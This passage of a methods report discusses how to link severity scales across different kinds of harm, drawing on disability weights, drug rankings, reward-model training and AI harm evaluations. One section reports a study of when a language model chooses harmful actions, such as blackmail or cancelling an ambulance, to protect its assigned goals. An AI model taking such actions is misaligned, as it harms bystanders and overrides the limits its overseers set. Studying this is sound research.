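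They tested this on six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. With 40,000 labelled pairs, reward models trained on random cross-prompt pairs did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were the middle two of ten by quality, where same-prompt training often produced a nearly useless reward model. When the answers were the best and worst of ten, cross-prompt pairs added little. Random pairs of answers to one prompt were almost as similar as the middle two, so the middle-two setting is closer to ordinary practice.

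The experiment provides limited evidence about severity. The researchers used existing reward models as judges. These models already score answers to all prompts on one scale, and the researchers added the same amount of noise to every pair, so the simulation assumed that comparing answers across prompts is no harder than comparing them within a prompt. The researchers also measured success by having each new reward model pick the best of 500 answers to the same prompt, which doesn't depend on the offsets. The gain therefore shows that cross-prompt labels improved the rankings within prompts, but the researchers didn't measure whether scores became more comparable between prompts.

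Networks that predict image quality show a similar result. In *Content-Diverse Comparisons improve IQA*, Thong, Costa Pereira and colleagues (2022) trained one network on pairs from the same scene and another on pairs from any scenes. Using pairs from any scenes raised the correlation between predicted and human rankings from 0.892 to 0.897 on the hardest of three test sets, and by 0.002 on each of the other two. The labels for these pairs came from existing ratings on a common scale, so mixing scenes gave the network more pairs to train on but added no new human judgements.

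Whether to compare harms that are far apart or close in severity depends on the goal. Sun and colleagues' argument for wide gaps applies when the developer only needs the order, because judges are more likely to pick the worse harm when the gap is wide. The standard-error formula favours close pairs for estimating the size of the gap, since a predictable vote gives little information about it. Sun and colleagues also conclude that comparisons should be between answers with fairly close rewards if the aim is to recover the rewards accurately.

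### Predicting a language model's choices between goals and harms

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested how well an offset and two units can join scales built separately. All the judgements came from one language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so they do not directly measure how severe people find these harms.

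The researchers first asked the model which of two goals it would be worse to fail at, using 14 goals that ranged from finishing a weekly status report to preventing a hundred deaths. They then asked it to compare harmful actions, such as leaking a meeting schedule, blackmailing someone or cancelling an ambulance. No question in this stage paired a goal with a harm, and the researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry scale, centred on zero, to each list. The order of the scores matched the model's choice for 99% of goal pairs and 98% of harm pairs.

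Next, the model faced 252 conflicts, one for each combination of 14 goals and 18 harms, in which it had to commit the harm or lose the goal. The researchers recorded the log odds that it would choose the harm and fitted

log odds = α + β_G × goal importance − β_H × harm severity

The constant α serves as the offset, and the two slopes convert each scale's unit into log odds on the cross-context question. These three numbers explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers left out of the fit. The goal scores alone explained 23% and the harm scores alone 30%. When the researchers withheld every conflict that involved a particular goal or harm, the figure was still 54% or 56%.

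Explaining 56% of the variation with three numbers is a good result, and it suggests that within-context scales remain useful once a few links connect them. Adding a separate constant for each type of harm, such as deception or coercion, raised the share only to 59%. Giving each goal and harm its own effect, estimated from the conflicts themselves, raised it to 81%, so much of the rest of the variation came from particular goals and harms that mattered more or less in the conflicts than their positions on their own lists implied.

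Some of the mismatch may come from the wording, since the questions within each list asked which outcome or action was worse, while the conflicts asked which outcome the model would prefer. A severity survey would need enough cross-context pairs to check individual harms, because two or three pairs would determine the offset and unit without revealing which harms don't fit.

### Reference harms

Researchers can also link contexts without asking anyone to compare a medical harm with a privacy harm. They put the same *reference harm* in both lists and assume it is equally severe in each. For example, a week off work with stress could follow from bad medical advice or from a leaked address. If doctors judge it to be as bad as a delayed treatment (M2) and lawyers judge it to be as bad as the ex-partner getting an address (P3), then M2 and P3 are equally severe under this assumption.

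A second reference harm sets the unit. Suppose doctors judge an hour on the phone sorting out a mistake to be as severe as needless worry (M1), and lawyers judge it to be as severe as a leaked email address (P1). The two reference harms then give the same two matches as before, so one medical point again equals two privacy points. The method works even if the lawyers judge more noisily than the doctors, as long as both panels agree on how severe each reference harm is. It is therefore attractive when each context needs its own experts.

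Examination boards do something similar when they *equate* two versions of a test. One year's students may be stronger than the next year's, so average marks can't show which version was harder. The board puts some of the same questions in both versions and assumes that their difficulty hasn't changed. Performance on the shared questions shows how the two groups of students differ, and any remaining difference in marks reflects the difficulty of the other questions. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe how LIVE's seven sessions of image ratings were realigned on the same principle, by using the repeated images to rescale the old scores linearly.

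### Whether a harm keeps its severity when it moves

Examiners have learned not to take the assumption for granted. Between 1984 and 1986, American reading scores in a national survey of schoolchildren fell implausibly far at two of the three ages tested. Many questions were the same in both years, but their order, timing and surrounding material changed in the 1986 booklets. In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), Beaton and Zwick reported a later experiment that gave similar groups of pupils the old and the new arrangements. The changes accounted for much of the fall.

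Ratings of wrongdoing also depend on the surrounding items. Allen Parducci's *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968) describes students who rated the same misdeeds in a list of either mostly mild or mostly nasty offences. Those given the nasty list rated the shared misdeeds more leniently. A 0-to-10 rating of a reference harm would therefore be unreliable. Pairwise comparisons are partly protected because leniency affects both harms in a pair.

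Using the same reference harm in two contexts doesn't guarantee that it means the same thing in both. A week off work might seem worse after a privacy leak because somebody violated the victim's rights, or worse after bad medical advice because the victim was already ill. The cause of a harm can be part of what makes it bad, so reference harms are less stable than exam questions, which keep the same wording and correct answer.

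Four outcomes appear on both of Jaipersaud and Creager's lists, including a life-threatening injury and the deaths of a hundred people. The language model fails to prevent these outcomes on the goal list but causes them on the harm list. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save would place the same hundred deaths differently on the two lists, so using the shared outcomes as reference harms would distort the offset.

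With three or more reference harms, an analyst can partly test the assumption. If it holds, plotting their privacy scores against their medical scores should give a straight line. In the example, where one medical point is worth two privacy points and the zeros match, a third reference harm that scores 0.6 in medicine should score 1.2 in privacy. If it scores 2.5, its severity probably differs between the two contexts, and the analyst can drop it. Two reference harms can't be tested this way because any two points lie on a straight line.

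However, if every reference harm gets worse by the same amount, they will still lie on a straight line, and the analyst will mistake the shift for part of the offset. With an error of one point, the analyst would predict 73% for a pair on which judges are evenly split. To detect the shift, the analyst has to ask judges to compare "a week off work because of bad medical advice" with "a week off work because of a leaked address". An even split would support the assumption. This is itself a cross-context pair, so reference harms reduce the number of cross-context questions needed but don't eliminate them.

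### What cross-context questions make people notice

Comparing harms of different kinds may be harder than comparing harms of the same kind, though this doesn't seem to be true of images. Mikhailiuk and colleagues cite earlier work in which comparisons between scenes were about as difficult as comparisons within one. Thurstone's students also compared arson with bootlegging, and very few of them left answers blank. But people can see both pictures, while a judge who compares an overdose with a leaked address has to imagine how each would affect somebody's life. A doctor may know little about stalking, so a cross-context survey should describe the consequences of each harm and not just name it.

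Extra difficulty is manageable because it mostly adds noise, which doesn't change where judgements split evenly. It is more serious that people may use different standards when they compare harms of different kinds. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2002) describes mock jurors setting punitive damages for a company whose product had left a child with burns and for a bank whose dealings had cost another bank millions. Jurors who saw only one case awarded more for the bank's loss, but those who saw both awarded more for the child's burns. The paper suggests that people judge a single case against others of its kind, and the loss was large for a financial loss while the burns were moderate for an injury. Jurors considered that a child's injury matters more than a bank's financial loss only when they compared the two cases.

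The reversal is a good argument for asking cross-context questions, because a within-context survey asks people to judge a case only against others of its kind. Features shared by every harm in a context cancel out of such a survey, but the evaluator needs them to set the offset. The joint comparison may overcorrect, however, because the contrast between a child and a bank is so striking that jurors ignore everything else. In a severity survey, judges might likewise call any bodily injury worse than any leak without considering how bad either one is. The evaluator can check for this by asking judges to compare a mild medical harm with a grave privacy harm. Judges who still pick the medical harm almost every time are probably responding to its category.

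The offset can also depend heavily on how the question describes the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager rewrote 94 of their conflicts as short fictional scenarios with the same goals and harms. The language model's log odds of choosing the harm fell by about 7.5 points, enough to turn an even chance into roughly 1 in 1,900. The slope relating the new log odds to the old was 1.10, so the unit barely changed. The order of the conflicts was only partly preserved, with a rank correlation of 0.69. People may be less sensitive to wording than this model, but a survey that uses only one wording can't test that. Asking the same cross-context pairs in two or three wordings would show how much the offset changes.

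## Anchoring severity to lives, risk, time or money

After two links have joined the scales, the medical harms score 0, 2.2 and 4.4, and the privacy harms score 0, 1.1 and 2.2. An overdose (M3) scores twice as high as a delayed treatment (M2) only because the scale sets needless worry (M1) at 0, although it is also a harm. The scores therefore don't show how many delayed treatments are as bad as one overdose.

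Judges can supply that ratio themselves if researchers ask them to trade off quantities such as numbers of people, years of life, risks of death or sums of money. Death also has a meaning outside the survey, which a reference harm such as a week off work may lack, so researchers can compare weights tied to death with weights from other studies.

### Five kinds of trade-off question

In a *person trade-off*, a judge decides how many people one programme must help to do as much good as another. If a judge thinks preventing 500 non-fatal overdoses does as much good as preventing 100 deaths, an overdose has a weight of 0.2 on a scale where death is 1. If the same judge matches 5,000 delayed treatments with the 100 deaths, a delay has a weight of 0.02. The calculation assumes that harm adds up across people, so that 500 overdoses are 500 times as bad as one. A judge who gives priority to the people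 facing the worst outcome will require more prevented overdoses to match the deaths, so the calculated weight will understate how bad they think an overdose is. A judge who thinks no number of overdoses could equal a death cannot give a number at all.

A *time trade-off* varies the length of life. Suppose an overdose has permanently damaged a patient's kidneys. The judge compares living ten years with the damage to living eight years in full health. If the two seem equally good, the judge would give up two years in ten to avoid the damage, so its weight is again 0.2. This calculation assumes that a year is worth the same whenever it comes. People who care less about distant years will give up the last two more readily, so the damage will look worse than they think it is.

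In a *standard gamble*, the patient can keep the damaged kidneys or have an operation that either restores full health or kills. If the judge finds the two options equal when the operation has a 90% chance of success, the weight is 0.1. This calculation is valid only if people value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. Someone who especially dislikes gambling with their life will insist on a safer operation, so their weight will make the damage look milder than they think it is. The same person could therefore honestly give answers that imply a weight of 0.2 with one method and 0.1 with the other.

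*Willingness to pay* measures a harm's severity by how much money people would pay to avoid it. If somebody would pay £10 to stop a stranger learning their email address and £200 to protect their home address, the second leak counts as 20 times as bad for them. This assumes that the two-hundredth pound matters as much to them as the first. Adding up different people's answers also assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone. A person with £300 in the bank can't offer £2,000 however frightened they are, so the total gives extra weight to the harms rich people fear.

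In *swing weighting*, a judge compares how much different improvements matter. The judge imagines a chatbot whose medical mistakes all end in overdoses and whose privacy leaks all reach violent ex-partners. The developer can either make all the medical harms as mild as needless worry or make all the privacy harms as mild as a leaked email address. If the judge would improve medicine first, that improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the judge decides how many points the privacy swing deserves. A score of 50 would mean that the step from M1 to M3 is twice the step from P1 to P3, which is the ratio of units in the linked scales. The method assumes that the value of improving medicine doesn't depend on how bad the leaks are. It provides a zero point only if each swing ends at "no harm".

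If the evaluator knows the shape of the curve that turns scores into weights, anchoring two harms is enough to fix the weights of all the others. The table uses weights of 0.02 for a delayed treatment and 0.2 for an overdose.

| Curve | M1 and P1 (score 0) | P2 (1.1) | M2 and P3 (2.2) | M3 (4.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Exponential | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

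The straight line can't be right, because it would count every leaked home address (P2) as an improvement. On the exponential curve, an overdose is about 32 times as bad as a leaked home address. Of the two chatbots at the start of the report, version B is worse if a dosing error is more than three times as bad as a leak, so it would clearly be worse if every dosing error led to an overdose.

### How the Global Burden of Disease study built its weights

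The largest application of this approach is the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares diseases by the years of healthy life people lose to them. It gives each condition a *disability weight* between 0 for full health and 1 for death. A person who lives ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 loses two healthy years, the same as somebody who dies two years early.

The first large set came from a panel of ten health experts, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. The experts answered person trade-off questions. Arnesen and Nord (1999) objected in *The value of DALY life* that one of these questions made the experts choose between extending the lives of healthy people and those of disabled people.

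For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) started over with the general public in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. They reduced 1,160 consequences of disease and injury to 220 health states and described each briefly in lay terms. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through an open website.

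Most questions were pairwise comparisons, in which respondents read about two people with different health states and said which was healthier. The household surveys used only the 108 states that could plausibly last a lifetime, so that respondents wouldn't confuse how bad a state was with how long it lasted. The researchers pooled 379,492 answers and fitted a probit regression, which is Thurstone's model with equal noise for every state. This gave each state a score on a scale with no meaningful zero.

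To anchor the scores, one version of the web survey added *population health equivalence* questions about 30 of the states. These are person trade-offs about preventing illness, so respondents don't have to value a disabled person's life against a healthy person's. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015), which reused the web survey, gives the wording. Respondents said which of two programmes had produced the greater health benefit. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The other prevented a larger number, chosen at random from 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000, from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems.

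A person who switches from the first programme to the second at 5,000 gives the illness a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. Each respondent saw only one number per question, so an answer shows only whether the weight is above or below some value. Salomon and colleagues used censored regression, which is designed for such answers, to estimate a weight for each of the 30 states.

In the last step, the researchers joined the two kinds of data by assuming that the logit of the weight, ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)), is a linear function of the score, because earlier evidence suggested that disability weights fit this shape. They estimated the line's slope and intercept from the 30 anchored states and used them to convert all 220 scores. For each state, they also simulated many values on the logit scale, with a spread that reflected disagreement between surveys, turned each value into a weight and published the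 average.

The weights depend heavily on the assumed curve. The weights for mild, moderate and severe anaemia are 0.005, 0.058 and 0.164. The step from mild to moderate is about twice the step from moderate to severe on the logit scale, but only half as large in weights. When weights are small, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm of the weight, so the weights of mild conditions rise roughly exponentially with their scores. The curve flattens towards death so that no weight can exceed 1.

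The assumed curve matters most for mild conditions, because the trade-off questions hardly cover them. The numbers offered correspond to weights between 0.67 and 0.1. A respondent who prefers to prevent the 1,000 deaths even when the alternative is 10,000 cases of illness shows only that the weight is below 0.1. Of the 220 published weights, 101 are below 0.1 and 58 are below 0.05. A weight below 0.05 means that more than 20 years in the state count as one year of life lost. These low weights may be good estimates, but they depend much more on the curve than the weights in the middle do.

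Salomon and colleagues called their results strong evidence against the view that assessments of disability vary widely between cultures. Each survey's scores correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. But these correlations concern the pairwise comparisons. Only web respondents answered the trade-off questions, and 93% of the web sample had higher education. The household surveys therefore support a common ordering of health states, and roughly common spacing, but they don't show that people in Tanzania and the United States would judge the same number of illnesses to be as bad as one death.

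The scale is also meant to measure only loss of health. The researchers left out other losses of welfare, which they expected to depend more on a person's society. The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 in the older set to 0.01 in the new one, possibly because an infertile person may be healthy and still have lost something important. The scale would leave out most of the harm of a leaked address for the same reason. An evaluator who wants to compare medical and privacy harms on one scale therefore has to ask which harm is worse overall, instead of using a health scale.

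### When people barely respond to the numbers

Haagsma and colleagues repeated the web survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, with 30,660 respondents and 255 health states. The pairwise comparisons worked well again. Each country's scores correlated with the pooled scores at between 0.94 and 0.98, and people who saw the same pair twice in the same order made the same choice 75% of the time.

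The trade-off questions didn't work. If everyone gave an illness a weight of 0.2, the share choosing the second programme would jump from 0% to 100% once it helped more than 5,000 people. Opinions vary, so the rise should be more gradual, but as the number of people helped went from 1,500 to 10,000, the share rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents, 16 in the middle group and 19 among the most educated. The answers also varied little between conditions of very different severity.

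Haagsma and colleagues suspect that many people answered at random, which would pull every percentage towards 50%. The volunteers in the earlier web survey, most of them highly educated, may have taken more care. The shallow slope alone doesn't show whether people were guessing or firmly refusing to trade lives against illnesses, since either way they would ignore the numbers.

The researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve between their own scores and the 2010 weights for the 172 states in both surveys, and used it to convert all their scores. Of the 172 converted weights, 82% fell within the earlier study's margins of error. The conversion itself produces some of this agreement. If the Europeans had thought every illness twice as bad relative to death as the 2010 respondents did, their published weights would have been the same. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that comparing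 the two sets shows only differences between non-fatal conditions.

Their survey also showed that the weights depend heavily on how conditions are described. The 2010 description of a treated spinal injury below the neck left out incontinence, and the injury had a surprisingly low weight of 0.047. With incontinence added, the weight was 0.298. This suggests that a survey of AI harms should describe what a leaked address leads to before asking how bad it is. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, a later revision of the weights, pooled the European data with the 2010 data.

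Later work has borrowed anchors deliberately. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, collected pairwise comparisons of 210 states from 3,994 Dutch people in June 2023 and converted the scores with the 2013 weights. They left out the equivalence questions because the general public had answered them poorly in earlier web surveys. They acknowledge that the trade-off between illness and death in their weights doesn't come from Dutch respondents.

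Medical experts used person trade-offs to produce an earlier Dutch set of weights, from 1997. Those weights ranged from 0 to 0.93, compared with 0.007 to 0.741 in the new set, and were higher on average. Haagsma and Charalampous conclude that a single study should not use both sets. Both the method and the respondents had changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

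### Putting death among the harms

If trade-off questions are too hard for the public, researchers could include the anchors among the items people compare. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) added "full health" and "being dead" to a list of 256 health states and had 5,916 people compare random pairs from the whole list. They converted the fitted scores to predicted probabilities, then rescaled these so that full health was 0 and being dead was 1.

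They also calculated weights in three other ways. One combined the pairs with equivalence questions, another used ratings from 0 to 100, and the third used standard gambles that started at a 50% chance of success and moved in steps of 5 percentage points. The table compares a mild acute infection with the last phase of a terminal illness, treated with medication.

| Source of the weights | Mild infection | Terminal illness | Ratio |
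|---|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease 2010 | 0.005 | 0.508 | 102 |
| Korea, pairs with "full health" and "being dead" | 0.111 | 0.733 | 6.6 |
| Korea, pairs and equivalence questions | 0.232 | 0.376 | 1.6 |
| Korea, ratings | 0.221 | 0.637 | 2.9 |
| Korea, standard gamble | 0.208 | 0.443 | 2.1 |

The standard gamble results imply that three people with a mild infection together suffer more in a week than one person dying of cancer. Few respondents would have agreed with that if asked directly. Guessing probably explains part of the result, since random answers pull the values for severe and mild conditions towards the same middle value. The results from the equivalence questions were even worse, with every condition between 0.2 and 0.5.

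Ock and colleagues preferred the weights from pairs alone because they were spread most evenly along the scale, were simple to calculate, and had a correlation of 0.796 with the 2010 weights. But an even spread isn't evidence of accuracy, and the correlation is only weak evidence because it doesn't depend on where zero is or how large the unit is. The weights based on equivalence questions had a slightly higher correlation, 0.802, even though they imply that a terminal illness is only 1.6 times as bad as a mild infection.

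The zero in the preferred set also looks wrong. A state with no problems in mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or mood had a weight of 0.116, so nine years in that state would count as about one year lost to death. The researchers point out that a separate Korean valuation study had a similar constant, 0.096, which suggests that people treat "full health" as better than having no listed problems.

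Votes between a mild infection and death are also nearly unanimous, so the estimated distance between them depends on comparisons with states in between and on the shape of the curve. A survey of AI harms that included "no harm" and "death" in its pairs would have the same problem at both ends of the scale.

### The same comparisons with two different anchors

Comparing different surveys can't isolate the effect of the anchor, because their respondents and questions also differ. Poenaru, Pemberton and colleagues (2017), in *Establishing disability weights for congenital pediatric surgical conditions*, held the comparisons fixed. They asked 78 people in Kenya and 76 in Canada, mostly health workers, to judge all 105 pairs of 15 untreated conditions that children are born with.

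The researchers then converted the scores in two ways. In the first, they used the participants' own time trade-offs, in which people imagined being the child's parent and giving up years of the child's life. In the second, they used the Global Burden of Disease weights from 1990 for five conditions on both lists. These are some of the results for Kenya:

| Condition | Time trade-off anchor | 1990 weights as anchor |
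|---|---|---|
| Cleft lip | 0.293 | 0.076 |
| Undescended testes | 0.317 | 0.115 |
| Severe spina bifida | 0.716 | 0.765 |
| Intestinal atresia (a blocked bowel) | 0.758 | 0.834 |

Both columns come from the same choices by the same people and rank the conditions in the same order. Multiplying a weight in the second column by 0.61 and adding 0.25 gives the weight in the first, so the two anchors produce scales that differ in both unit and offset.

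This difference is enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a hospital can prevent either five cases of cleft lip or one case of intestinal atresia (a blocked bowel) each year. With the time trade-off anchor, the five cleft lips are the greater harm, at 1.47 against 0.76 for the atresia. With the other anchor, the atresia is the greater harm, at 0.83 against 0.38 for the five cleft lips.

Neither anchor is clearly right. Participants could trade only whole decades out of a 60-year life, so a parent who would give up two years to spare a child a cleft lip had to answer none or ten. The 1990 weights for cleft lip and palate counted disability only in the first five years of life, although many people in poorer countries live with these conditions untreated for much longer. Anchoring to these weights also gives mild hypospadias, a misplaced opening of the urethra, a weight of exactly 0 in Kenya.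 The line that fits the other conditions would put it slightly below zero, which is as impossible as a negative weight for a leaked address.

Poenaru and colleagues describe the two sets of weights as generally similar and report an agreement of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the five conditions that also had 1990 weights. They recommend the time trade-off anchor because it came from the same participants and didn't depend on another study's list. This seems reasonable, but an evaluator who adds up harms should calculate the total with both anchors and check whether the conclusion changes.

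### Paying for better answers

After proving that choices between answers to the same prompt can't determine trade-offs between prompts, Whitfill and Slocum proposed money as the common measure for AI training. Five labellers compared more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers and stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair valued at 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was more formal. The labellers reported that giving an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better answer.

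Whitfill and Slocum then trained one chatbot on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On new pairs, the two favoured the better answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). With each pair weighted by its stated amount, the chatbot trained on amounts did better (56.7% against 52.8%), but it did worse on pairs that differed only in style (55.6% against 66.7%). The method should produce this pattern, since it gives up small improvements to get large ones. On Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4, the chatbot trained on amounts won 5.9% of its contests and the other won 3.8%.

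A separate simulation took the amounts from an existing reward model. The chatbot trained on these amounts reached a higher average reward after 2,000 steps than the one trained on choices did after 14,000. The amounts had no human error, so the simulation shows how useful strength of preference is when the trainer knows it exactly.

The amounts people gave are less reliable because the labellers didn't pay anything, and people often say they would pay more than they do when the money is real. The theory also assumes that the value of money doesn't change as a person spends it, which is more plausible when they are paying for a better chatbot answer than when they are paying to prevent an overdose. Five labellers are also too few to represent how a population would trade off different improvements.

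To combine the labellers' answers, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which prevents a rich or generous labeller from dominating. The division changes nothing when there is only one labeller, but with five it determines how much each one counts. Another problem is that it assumes everyone's preferences vary equally in strength, so a labeller who cares intensely about safety gets the same spread as one who cares mildly about everything. The resulting numbers are also no longer in dollars.

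The amounts measure the improvement from one answer to another, so they help set the scale's unit but don't fix its zero point. For severity weights, the evaluator would need to ask how much people would pay to avoid each harm entirely.

### Swing weighting and the harms of drugs

The British drug ranking in *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) is probably the best-known attempt to combine very different harms in one total. At a one-day workshop, experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and 0 meant no harm. Each criterion was therefore a context with its own unit but a meaningful zero.

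The experts used swing weighting to make the units comparable. They took two criteria at a time and judged which had the more important difference between no harm and the most harmful drug on each criterion. Economic cost received about 13% of the total weight, and deaths caused directly by a drug's toxicity about 5%. The experts therefore judged the economic damage done by the costliest drug to be a larger harm than the deaths caused by the most lethal one, which doesn't mean that they cared more about money than about lives.

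Alcohol came first with a total of 72 out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Its position depended on the weight given to harm to others, which was 54% of the total. Alcohol scored 46 points for harm to others and 26 for harm to users, while crack scored 17 and 37. Crack would overtake alcohol only if the weight on harm to users rose from 46% to about 69%. Publishing such thresholds is good practice because readers who disagree with the weights can see whether their own would change the result.

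Rolles and Measham (2011) argued in *Questioning the method and utility of ranking drug harms in drug policy* that the ranking mixes the harms of drugs with the harms of drug laws. For example, some heroin deaths happen because illegal heroin varies in strength. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) argued in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* that governments shouldn't base drug laws on a single ranking of harm. A small panel also can't speak for the public on how much crime matters compared with addiction, because the answer depends on values as much as expertise.

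Swing weights are also easy to get wrong. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjust their weights too little when the range of a criterion changes. A judge might give "medicine" a high weight because medicine sounds important, even if the worst medical harm on the list is a day of needless worry.

The ranking's totals also combine how bad each case is with how many cases there are. Alcohol, for example, scores high for harm to others partly because so many people drink. A chatbot evaluator who multiplied such a score by the number of incidents would count frequency twice. When using swing weighting for severity, the evaluator should therefore tell judges to compare one case of each harm, or the same stated number of cases.

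## How severity is assigned in AI evaluation and software security

An evaluator who needs severity weights could borrow them from an existing scheme for medical advice, harmful prompts, AI incidents, household robots or software flaws. In most of these schemes, the designer's choice of words or numbers sets the offset and the unit between different kinds of harm. None of the AI schemes below includes judgements of how many cases of one harm would be as bad as one case of another.

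### Multipliers chosen for stable rankings

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested the medical advice of language models on 100 cases from ten specialties. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, 7 and 3 mean mild harm, and 4 to 6 mean the action's benefit is uncertain. Every specialty uses the same World Health Organization definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm. These definitions fix the offset between specialties, provided that cardiologists and dermatologists interpret them the same way.

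The unit comes from multipliers that count a moderate harm as much as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as much as 24. The researchers tried a grid of possible multipliers and checked how closely each combination's ranking of the models agreed with the rankings from neighbouring combinations. They then chose the lowest multipliers that reached a rank correlation of 0.95 within a region of the grid where rankings were stable.

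A stable ranking shows that a small error in the multipliers would hardly change the result, but not that 24 is close to the right number. Suppose one model causes 2 severe and 30 mild harms, and another causes 5 severe harms and no mild ones. If a mild harm counts as 1 and a severe harm as 24, the models total 78 and 120, so the first ranks as safer, as it would with a multiplier of 20 or 28. With a multiplier of 5, the totals are 40 and 25, so the second ranks as safer, as it would at 4 or 6. (NOHARM's main score is more complicated than a sum, but the multipliers have the same role in it.) Because the ranking is stable around both 24 and 5, choosing between them requires a judgement about the harms themselves.

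Rankings are especially stable when the multipliers are very large. If a severe harm counted as a million mild ones, the ranking would depend almost entirely on severe harms, and changing the million to two million would make no difference. A search for stability therefore tends to favour extreme multipliers, which is a good reason to take the lowest ones that give a stable ranking. Showing that the ranking stays the same for every multiplier a sensible physician might defend would be more informative, because then nobody would need to know the right one.

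The rule for combining the three physicians' ratings also affects the weights. An action counts as severe only if all three call it severe, and otherwise it drops one level. If each physician independently has a 90% chance of calling a harm severe, all three will do so 73% of the time. If the chance is 70%, all three will do so only 34% of the time. Harms in a specialty whose experts disagree more will therefore drop from a weight of 24 to 8 more often, even if the average physician thinks them just as bad. Wu and colleagues adopted the rule because severe ratings are noisy and carry the most weight. The rule guards against one alarmed physician tripling the weight of an error.

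They also report that the physicians' ratings agreed for 95.5% of the actions judged appropriate or inappropriate. They count ratings within three neighbouring points, such as 7, 8 and 9, as agreement. But these three ratings correspond to weights of 1, 8 and 24, so physicians who agree by this definition can still differ widely on severity.

One of the paper's results doesn't use the multipliers. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the models, compared with 37% for doing nothing. A reader who distrusts the ratio of 24 to 1 can use these figures instead, although they exclude milder harms.

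### A rating scale with an example at each end

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about how to traffic children across borders. The raters used their own values to place everything else between the two.

All 100 people rated all 150 prompts, so a prompt can't get a high average just because its raters were strict. The ratings also show differences between kinds of harm that within-context comparisons cancel out. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime tended to get higher ratings than those involving psychological or social harm.

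The two examples fix the ends of the scale for everyone, but nothing fixes the spacing in between. One rater might give a request for help with shoplifting 50 because it falls about halfway along a list that runs from innocent to terrible requests. Another might give it 1 because they consider trafficking a child at least a hundred times worse. Both have followed the instructions, but only the second rater's numbers could serve as severity weights. The scale also has no room above 100 for a request that a rater considers far worse than trafficking, such as help with starting a pandemic.

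Some of the differences between raters were systematic. Those with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. As with the demographic groups that Mishra and colleagues studied, the ratings alone don't establish whether these groups see different amounts of harm or only use the scale differently. Raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

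The ratings have another drawback for an evaluator who counts incidents. A prompt is a request, so its rating probably reflects both how likely the request is to lead to harm and how bad the harm would be. Multiplying such a rating by an estimated probability would count the probability twice.

### Levels matched by description

A table can describe several kinds of harm at each level of severity and treat everything at the same level as equally bad. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used one in a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI, such as cyberattacks and loss of privacy. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The table defined the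 levels for ten areas of harm, four of which appear here in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | minor injuries at most | under $10,000 | minor restrictions at most | contained leak of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | severe restrictions on thousands | identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
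| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | widespread violations affecting thousands | identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | systematic violations affecting up to millions | data of over 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | global abolition of rights | total surveillance |

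The rows fix the offsets, so the offsets are correct only if the descriptions in each row are equally bad. The researchers adapted the descriptions from existing frameworks and adjusted them after six experts thought aloud while using the scale. They acknowledge that the descriptions may still not match. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule, at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

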